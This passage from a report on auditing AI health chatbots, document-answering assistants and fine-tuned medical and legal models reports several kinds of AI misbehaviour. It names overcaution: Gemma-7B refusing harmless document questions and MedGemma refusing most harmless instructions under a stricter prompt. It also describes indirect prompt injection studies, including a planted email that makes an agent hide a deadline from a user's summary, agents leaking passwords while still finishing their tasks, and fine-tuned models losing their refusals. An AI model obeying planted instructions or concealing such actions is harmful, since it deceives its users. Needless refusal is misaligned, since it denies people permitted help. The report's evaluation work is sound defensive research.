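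Some of the alterations are more realistic than others. The program that added typing errors inserted or replaced random letters, which produced "feWw days" and "gshould". Real people are more likely to hit a neighbouring key, spell a word by ear or accept a wrong autocorrection. A language model wrote the dramatic messages, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. Hesitation can be medically relevant, since a patient who thinks they might have had a seizure gives a doctor weaker evidence than one who is sure.

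### Would a clinician change the advice too?

If a clinician would also respond differently to the two messages, the change in a model's advice may not be a mistake. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave altered texts to 36 medical students and four models. They reported that the students' decisions were steadier when a patient's gender or style of writing changed, but their measure makes this hard to judge. They used mutual information, which expresses how much the decision on the original text helps to predict the decision on the altered one:

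mutual information = Σ P(a, b) · log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) · P(b))],

where a is the yes-or-no decision on the original text and b the decision on the altered one. Anyone who gives the same answer in nearly every case gets a low score, because there is little to predict. Suppose a model recommends managing at home for the same 2 of 100 patients both times. It has been perfectly consistent, but its score is only about 0.10. A student who recommends it for 40 of 100 patients and changes the decision for 10 of them, five in each direction, scores about 0.35. The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home, so their low scores may partly reflect caution.

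The students' recommendations were much less consistent in another part of the study. When they read GPT-4's summary of a simulated conversation, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often than when they read the original case. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. If a clinic's chatbot summarises patients' messages for a nurse, its auditor therefore needs to test what the nurse decides after reading the summary.

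### Scoring the advice

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a finished product, the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They used 60 cases in 16 versions each and found under-triage in 52% of emergencies. Some versions played down the symptoms, which multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Race, gender and obstacles to getting care had no significant effect. Playing down symptoms is a useful addition to a robustness test because patients and their families do it.

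The 52% figure comes from only four of the cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It also depends on the form of the answer. The test required a single letter, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and did not allow the product to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each case to six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They presented it both in the original text and reworded as a patient might put it, and let the models answer with a letter or in their own words.

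| Message | Answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Own words | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording | Own words | 78.7% | 50% |

Every reply behind the 50% told the patient to get care the same day, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. Many replies added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. Two automated judges had to score only the main recommendation, so they recorded a C, meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The letter format can also make a model look worse than its advice. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 replies it wrote in its own words.

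Since the models produced a new reply for each format, some of these differences may be real changes in the advice. Either way, an auditor who wants to know what patients will read has to score the full reply. About 60% of the free replies in this study made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before anyone could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can receive them before the auditor scores its final advice.

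Patients also have to understand conditional advice and act on it. *CARE-Bench* gives an example in which a dizzy user has to read to the end of a long reply to find out what to do next. A clinician may score such a reply as correct even if many patients would stop reading halfway.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use a model's medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

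The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, imagined themselves in up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

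When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did about equally well at choosing an action. An experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in the choice of action, so the models may still have given a benefit smaller than that.

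The fall from 95% to below 35% in identifying relevant conditions probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy. A response counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Long lists gave no advantage in choosing an action, because only one action was right, and accuracy on that task fell by at least 12 points on average. This fall was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Command R+ but not for Llama 3.

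Bean and colleagues then looked for where the exchange failed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario, which suggests that people had left out information the models needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

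People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Two people sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers, but only the person who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. A doctor would have asked the other person how the headache began. An auditor can build a test from this by removing one important symptom from a message and checking whether the chatbot asks about it before giving advice.

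Exam scores did not predict any of these problems. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario gave a correct response.

### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in 300 conversations about the same scenarios. The simulated patients did much better than the human participants, choosing the right action in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%.

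Besides being too optimistic, the simulation was little help in showing a developer which scenarios cause trouble. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing the right action in one scenario than in another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on ten scenarios per model. The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

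The instructions for the simulated patient probably explain part of this. GPT-4o was told to act as if it had no medical knowledge and to use everyday language, but it wasn't told to make the kinds of mistakes real participants made, such as forgetting a symptom, asking a leading question or misreading the reply. A simulator that made such mistakes might predict human results better, but an auditor would first have to compare it with real people using the same application.

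Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did to forecast the behaviour of new models, avoids some of these problems because the messages come from people. It can show how a new model responds to an incomplete description. But the person in the recorded conversation never read the new reply, so a replay can't show whether a patient would understand it or follow its advice.

### Newer models and products

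The models in the Oxford experiment are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether people using them would do any better.

The evidence on models alone is mixed. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study that gave 22 versions of ChatGPT the cases of 45 real patients. Accuracy rose across the early versions but very little after GPT-4. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable advice in 90% of cases after they added an instruction to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care. They ran this test only once, but it suggests that a deployer can improve triage through the system prompt. A health product is not necessarily better than a general model. On the basic versions of the 60 cases, ChatGPT Health gave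 acceptable advice 80.0% of the time, compared with an average of 81.8% for the six general models.

Results from real patients are also encouraging. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company. It was also small for a safety test. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, a study of 98 patients would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no such case.

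Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment...*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of an AI symptom-assessment tool. Patients were less uncertain after using it and used healthcare more appropriately. This is good evidence that software can help people decide where to seek care, but such a tool works differently from a general chatbot that relies on the user to decide what to mention.

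A trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, comes closest to repeating the Oxford experiment with a newer model. It enrolled 6,360 people, compared DeepSeek with a search engine and finished in July 2025. Its results do not appear to be public yet. For now, there is good reason to expect current models to know more medicine than those in the Oxford experiment, but much less evidence that the public makes better decisions with them.

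### Testing a health chatbot

Several parts of the model-level test carry over to a health chatbot. The auditor can still send pairs of messages that describe the same case in different ways, repeat the originals to measure random variation, and compare the results for different groups of patients. The auditor also needs to count errors towards too little care separately from errors towards too much. These tests can be run on the finished application, including its system prompt and filters, and are cheap enough to repeat after every update.

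The provider's robustness score does not apply to the deployed chatbot, because it depends on how the test questions were altered and how the replies were scored. The deployer's logs, used with patients' consent, are the best source of realistic misspellings, slang and missing information. The auditor should have clinicians score a sample of complete replies and use their scores to check any automated judge. If the chatbot asks a question during a test, the auditor can give a prepared answer so that the conversation continues.

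The chatbot also has to be tested with people, and the test should score what they decide to do after using it. If 43% of people choose the right action with a search engine, a deployer who hopes to raise this to 53% would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Scenarios are a safe way to start, but people who imagine a severe headache aren't in pain or frightened, so a chatbot that does well in these tests still needs a supervised trial with patients.

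## Assistants that answer from documents or use tools: red-teaming

Red-teaming a model on its own is a poor guide to the safety of an assistant that answers from an organisation's documents or uses tools. Even harmless documents can lead a model to answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse, and outsiders can hide instructions in the material it reads. The most common failure in published incidents, though, is that the assistant gives people false information.

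### One question, five steps

Suppose a customer writes to the airline's assistant: "My grandmother died and I flew home yesterday. Can I still get the bereavement discount?" The airline gives this discount only to people who ask before they travel. The assistant handles the question in five steps, and each can go wrong.

1. **Query.** A program turns the message into search terms. If it shortens the message to "bereavement discount", it loses the fact that the customer has already flown.
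2. **Search.** Another program looks for matching passages. It may return last year's rules, or a general page about the discount that doesn't mention the deadline.
3. **Input.** The application places the passages in the model's input, next to the question. It may cut one off just before the exception, and a passage written by an outsider may contain instructions meant for the model.
4. **Answer.** The model writes a reply. It may overlook the deadline, or fill a gap with what it learned in training about other airlines.
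5. **Filter.** A filter checks the reply for abuse, violence and similar content. A polite but wrong answer about a discount passes.

A model audit covers only the fourth step, and usually without any documents in the input.

### Safe documents, unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, found that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from fetched documents, made most models less safe. A deployer might expect it to make them safer, since the deployer chooses the documents.

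The researchers asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Mistral, 5,592 harmful questions. The questions came from existing red-teaming collections and covered 16 kinds of risk, such as malware and misinformation. Each model answered every question twice, once without documents and once with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia that a standard keyword search had picked for that question. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

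Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers when given documents. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. This model gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Telling the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

Two automated judges used by An and colleagues found harmful material in only 5.3% of the sets of five Wikipedia paragraphs, so dangerous information in Wikipedia itself probably doesn't explain most of the unsafe answers. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers in each case.

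| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Harmful documents had a much larger effect, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed documents rated safe. In a sample of these answers, the researchers found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, such as using an article about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its training, although it was instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly consists of short questions without documents, doesn't carry over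 well to summarising sources.

Adding documents changed the models' rates of unsafe answers more than it changed their safety ranking. The models that were safest without documents were mostly still the safest with them, so a model audit can help a deployer choose a model even though it can't predict how often the finished assistant will fail. The exception was Gemma-7B, which moved up the ranking because it was bad at the task. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it refused 22% of the time and was right only 42.5% of the time. An auditor who measured only unsafe answers would have mistaken its poor performance for caution.

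The researchers also tested whether red-teaming methods made for bare models work on retrieval systems. They used two programs that search for a string of text that makes the model answer a harmful question when added to it. On Llama-3-8B, the strings often worked against the bare model, but most failed once documents were in the input. Strings found by searching with the documents included worked better. However, adding a string to the question changed which documents the system retrieved, so attacks often failed against the full system even when they had worked on a fixed set of documents. The experiment covered only 50 questions on each of two models, but it suggests that a model audit can overstate the danger from a particular attack and also miss plain questions that become dangerous once the assistant has documents.

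### Which documents cause the problem

Later experiments deliberately varied the documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, documents including one that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and documents on unrelated harmless topics.

Documents that contained the answer made the largest difference. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6% of questions without documents and to 41% with such a document, and Qwen-2.5-7B went from 16% to 83%. All of these documents came from Wikipedia, so a deployer could easily have such a page in a collection that nobody considers dangerous. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer had a much weaker effect. With these, three models gave roughly as many unsafe replies as they did without documents,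 or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and only Qwen gave clearly more.

In the Bloomberg study, An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if both judges agreed, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained part of an answer. The newer experiment confirms that safe documents can cause unsafe answers, but this happened in only a minority of the models tested.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found a more general effect with real web pages. They gave eight open models harmful requests together with pages that ranged from warnings against the behaviour to material that helped with it, and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average rating was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with pages on unrelated topics, 2.25 with pages that argued against the behaviour and 2.91 with the most helpful pages. The researchers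 think a relevant page, even a warning, brings out dangerous knowledge that the model already has. Six closed models showed the same pattern, but for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet the warnings added less than 0.1 points.

An auditor should put the deployer's real documents in the input and ask harmful questions close to their subject. For a pharmacy's assistant, questions about misusing medicines are more important than questions about explosives. The auditor should also check why the assistant refuses. When given unrelated documents, the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often refused because the documents didn't contain the answer. An assistant that refuses for this reason may comply as soon as someone adds a document that contains the answer.

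An audit can miss a whole category of harm if the judge's policies don't cover it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of answers about fraud as unsafe and WildGuard flagged 16.2%, while ShieldGemma, whose four policies don't cover fraud, flagged 0.2%. A bank that relied on ShieldGemma would therefore detect almost none of the unsafe answers about fraud.

### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

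Ordinary red-teaming assumes a user who wants harmful output, but in an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material the assistant will read, such as an email, a product review or a file, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack is possible because the model receives its system prompt, the user's question and the fetched documents together as text. It is trained to obey some parts and treat the rest as information, but it doesn't always distinguish between them.

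A test of the chat window misses indirect prompt injection because the hostile text arrives by another route. The visible reply may also look normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that a user asks to check for urgent emails. A planted message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline.

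Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition on such cases, with support from several AI companies and the UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the actions, and an automated judge scored the reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

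Even at 0.5%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. But the participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. The models are also no longer the newest. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures, attributed to OpenAI, of 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The failure rates are therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, so a deployer who looked only at the direct score would expect far fewer failures than the indirect score implies.

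### Scoring attacks and completed work together

Attack success rates, like refusal rates, need a second measure alongside them, because an assistant that does nothing will never carry out an attacker's instruction. The auditor gives the assistant the same task with and without a planted instruction, and each time records whether it completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

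*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that used a computer's command line to carry out 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files. It planted 56 kinds of attack, such as instructions to leak passwords, where the agent would come across them. On average, the attacker succeeded in 19.6% of attacked runs. The table shows results for five of the models, as scored by an automated judge.

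| Model | Attack success | Work completed, no attack | Work completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

Sonnet's low attack success rate came from a spending limit that cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as resistance to attacks. GPT-5, by contrast, often treated planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task. Since 26.3% and 94.3% add up to 120.6%, at least 20.6% of its attacked runs must have completed both the user's task and the attack, which would have given those users little reason to suspect anything.

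The two rates also give a range for how often each model finished the work and ignored the attack, which is what a deployer wants. GPT-5 did both in between 68.0% and 73.7% of attacked runs, and Haiku in between 44.2% and 52.6%. GPT-5 therefore did both more often, even though it was hijacked three times as often. A deployer whose agent can reach customer records might still prefer Haiku, while one whose agent only drafts text might prefer GPT-5. An audit should report how often each combination of outcomes occurred, because the two averages only give a range.

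The judge read a record of each run, and a comparison with human ratings showed that it tended to miss successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues also used programs to look for concrete traces, such as a changed password file. For GPT-5.4, these programs found successful attacks in 19.6% of runs, while the judge found them in 12.6%. Auditors should therefore check what has changed in the systems an agent can reach, as well as what the agent wrote.

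Defences should also be scored on both attack success and task completion. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 7.5% of attacks succeeded against both DeBERTa and PromptArmor, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with it. In the same experiment, attacks from older test cases never succeeded, even without a defence, while newly written ones succeeded 17.5% of the time. A score of zero on a well-known public test may therefore mean only that the test is out of date.

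Two other tests from November 2026 show that attack success depends heavily on the model and the kind of attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports success rates from 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. All five models still completed about 80% to 90% of their tasks under attack, so here too a user would often have received finished work. For *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers planted instructions in documents that models used to produce compliance records. These attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. Sonnet 5 never obeyed a plain command to override its instructions, so an auditor who tried only that would have found nothing. The researchers didn't score whether the models' normal output was correct, so this test can't show whether resisting attacks made the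 models less useful.

### Wrong answers about an organisation's own rules

The question about the bereavement discount comes from a real case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's rules didn't allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

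The decision doesn't say how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular. But it does show that an answer can be polite, and harmless by the standards of any red-teaming collection, and still be a failure for the deployer. The chatbot linked to the page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. An auditor who gave credit for citing the right source would have passed an answer over which the airline lost a lawsuit.

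New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in October 2023, used a language model. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it had told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. Shops can legally refuse cash in much of the United States, so the third answer could pass a general test of truthfulness.

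An answer from one of these assistants fails if it contradicts the organisation's current rules or leaves out a condition that changes what the person should do. The auditor needs test questions based on the rules, especially their deadlines and exceptions, and correct answers written by someone who knows the rules. Some questions should assume the wrong answer, as customers' questions often do.

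User ratings are a weak substitute. Moffatt might well have given the chatbot five stars, since the mistake only became apparent when the airline refused the claim. Even users who know they didn't get what they needed can give high ratings. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students to report on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but the students didn't achieve their goal in 23.1% of conversations. Longer exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with a single question and answer. The sample is small, and students chose which conversations to report, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. A deployer can still copy the method by asking customers what they wanted to do and whether they managed it.

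### RealHarm

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from real incidents instead of a list of possible risks. They reviewed more than 700 reports from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept those with credible evidence of what the user and the chatbot had written, which left 68 conversations. They also wrote a safe version of each conversation, keeping the user's messages and changing the chatbot's replies so that they no longer cause harm.

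False or invented information was the most common problem, appearing in more than a third of the incidents. Replies that didn't fit the conversation and users deliberately getting a chatbot to break its rules were the next most common, at roughly 10% each. Incidents of the second kind tended to do the deployer more damage. Most incidents mainly harmed the deployer's reputation, and about one in ten created a legal risk. Deployers shut down the application in 12% of cases and repaired it in 19%. These figures cover incidents that became public, so they probably overstate the share of embarrassing or funny failures and understate the share of less noticeable ones, such as a wrong answer that a customer never questions.

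Le Jeune and colleagues then tested whether filters would have stopped these conversations. They also asked general models to act as filters, using the collection's own list of harms.

| Filter | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
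| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

(The paper's own false positive rates divide false alarms by all flagged conversations instead of by all safe ones, so the counts are easier to interpret.)

OpenAI's filter would have missed 60 of the 68 incidents, while LLM Guard would have blocked about half of the harmless conversations. Most of these products screen for toxic or dangerous content and cannot check whether an airline really offers a discount. Many also evaluate only one message at a time.

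The general models did far better, but the test favoured them. Their instructions listed the categories the researchers had drawn from these same incidents, and some incidents were famous enough that they may have appeared in the models' training data. GPT-4o had also drafted the safe versions it later had to recognise as safe. The results still suggest giving the filter the deployer's own definition of failure and the whole conversation. The filter would also need the rules to catch false statements about them.

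### Can parts that pass separately fail together?

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors neglect how the parts of an application affect one another. Each part changes what the next one receives, so effects can add up, cancel out or produce something new. Which parts run may depend on the input. Different organisations control different parts, and usually none can see the whole application. According to Neumann and Singh, tests of single parts miss these effects, and a test of the finished product may detect a bad result without revealing its cause.

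In one example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database. A classifier labels the remark and these messages as a crisis, and the model responds with a crisis plan. The passing remark about stress leads to a formal report to the employer, although no part of the system has obviously malfunctioned.

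The paper has no measurements, but other experiments support its main claim. In the Bloomberg study, models that were almost always safe on their own became less safe when given documents that had passed a safety check. Nawal and colleagues isolated an interaction more precisely by keeping the model, the page and the harmful request the same and changing only when the model fetched the page. The average harm score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.44 when it had fetched the page in an earlier turn. They also tested a filter that reads the request and the page together. It stopped 86% of harmful requests, but only 35% of the same pages when they came with a neutral request for a summary.

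Parts don't always interact in ways that separate tests would miss, however. If a filter is equally good at catching every kind of harmful answer, then

harmful answers that reach the user = harmful answers written × share the filter misses.

Nawal and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether multiplying separate test results predicts the rate of harmful replies in the full application. Without web pages, 28.7% of replies were harmful, and a filter on the model's output reduced this to 3.6%, so the filter missed about one in eight harmful replies. With web pages, 47.1% of replies were harmful before filtering. One eighth of that is 5.9%, and the measured rate after filtering was 5.1%. Multiplying the separate results would therefore have given a good, slightly cautious estimate, assuming that the filter test used a similar mix of models to the main experiment. The filter also wrongly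 flagged 21% to 25% of harmless replies.

An auditor can't know in advance which combinations will behave this predictably, so the finished application needs its own test. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because five parts that can each be on or off make 32 versions. The auditor can run fewer tests by starting with the complete application and, if it fails, changing one part at a time. This can miss a problem that needs two changes to fix, but it addresses much of Neumann and Singh's objection that product tests don't reveal causes.

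The deployer can make faults easier to trace by recording the search terms, the passages found, the model's draft and the filter's result. If the assistant wrongly promises a bereavement discount, the record may show that the search terms didn't mention that the customer had already flown. The airline would then need to fix the search, and switching to a model with a better safety score wouldn't help.

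Results can also change when a deployer keeps the model but replaces the software around it. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models and tasks in two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second try even in the original software, since the researchers picked attacks that had succeeded once. But the rate also varied between models, from 9% to 36%, and the most vulnerable models in the first test weren't always the most vulnerable in the second. A deployer who moves an agent to new software therefore has to repeat the attack tests, even if the model is the same.

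## Medical and legal models made by fine-tuning: does the starting model's safety survive?

A hospital or law firm can get a specialist model by having a general one fine-tuned on medical or legal text. This usually makes the model less safe, even if the training examples contain nothing harmful. The drop in safety varies too much for a client to estimate it from an audit of the starting model.

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) compared 100 models to test whether safety results carry over from a starting model to its fine-tuned versions. The set included widely used medical and legal models, open models fine-tuned under controlled conditions, and the starting models. They ran both general and field-specific safety tests. Harmless fine-tuning often changed the results substantially, and many models improved on some tests while getting worse on others.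 A client who ran a single test could conclude that fine-tuning had made a model safer when another test would have shown the opposite.

### How much refusals weaken

*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates before and after fine-tuning for 16 combinations of model and training data. The researchers tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on maths problems, code, general instructions, medical text or legal text, using the same settings and one pass through the data in every run. They sent each model harmful requests from seven public collections before and after tuning, and averaged the seven refusal rates. The table shows the change in this average in percentage points.

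| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 tuned models refused harmful requests less often than before tuning. The legal version of Llama-3.1-8B refused only 51.9% of them, down from about 80%. The subject of the training data is a poor predictor of how much refusals drop. Tuning on code lowered the refusal rate by 64.5 percentage points in the smaller Llama but only 0.3 in Qwen.

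Results also differ widely between tests, which the averages don't show. After medical tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in the HarmBench collection but 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. A language model trained for the purpose judged each HarmBench reply, while a program checked whether each AdvBench reply began with a standard refusal. If medical tuning had led the model to decline in a doctor's words, the program would have counted those replies as compliance. An auditor could check this by reading a sample of the replies.

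Seth and colleagues built a clinical assistant by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a client who checked only that score would have seen little sign of the problem.

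The researchers then tried to restore the lost refusals. Their simplest method takes the difference in weights between a model with extra safety training and the same model without it, and adds some or all of that difference to the clinical assistant. With all of it added, the assistant refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and got 20.7% of exam questions right, which is worse than guessing among four answers. With a fifth of it added, the HarmBench refusal rate rose to 72.0% and the exam score stayed at 50.0%. A more selective method, SafeMerge, reached the same refusal rate with an exam score of 53.1%, and took about four seconds. The repaired assistant's refusal rate was still 15 points below the starting model's. A client who applies such a repair has made a new model and needs to repeat the tests.

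### Medical models that became safer

Medical tuning doesn't always weaken safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested models as the planner of a simulated hospital robot. Each prompt contained a description of a patient's room, a list of 11 actions the robot could take, and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. An automated judge recorded a violation if the response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

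The study compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, and seven of the medical models had lower violation rates. The average difference favoured the medical models by 3.4 points, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The smaller version of Google's MedGemma broke the principles more often than its counterpart, and the larger version less often.

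The starting models may explain part of the contrast with Seth and colleagues' results. Their models refused most harmful requests before tuning. In the robot study, all 17 Llama models, which included most of the medical models, broke the principles in more than 60% of cases. If a model already carries out most harmful instructions, tuning can remove few refusals. An auditor should therefore report the tuned model's own failure rate as well as the change, because a model can be no worse than before and still be unfit for use.

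Nakao and Takemoto also tested whether a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly would help the 17 models that failed most often. It reduced their average violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6%, but it also made the smaller MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. A client who plans to make up for weaker refusals with a stricter system prompt should test that prompt on the tuned model with both harmful and harmless requests.

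### Bad advice on harmless questions

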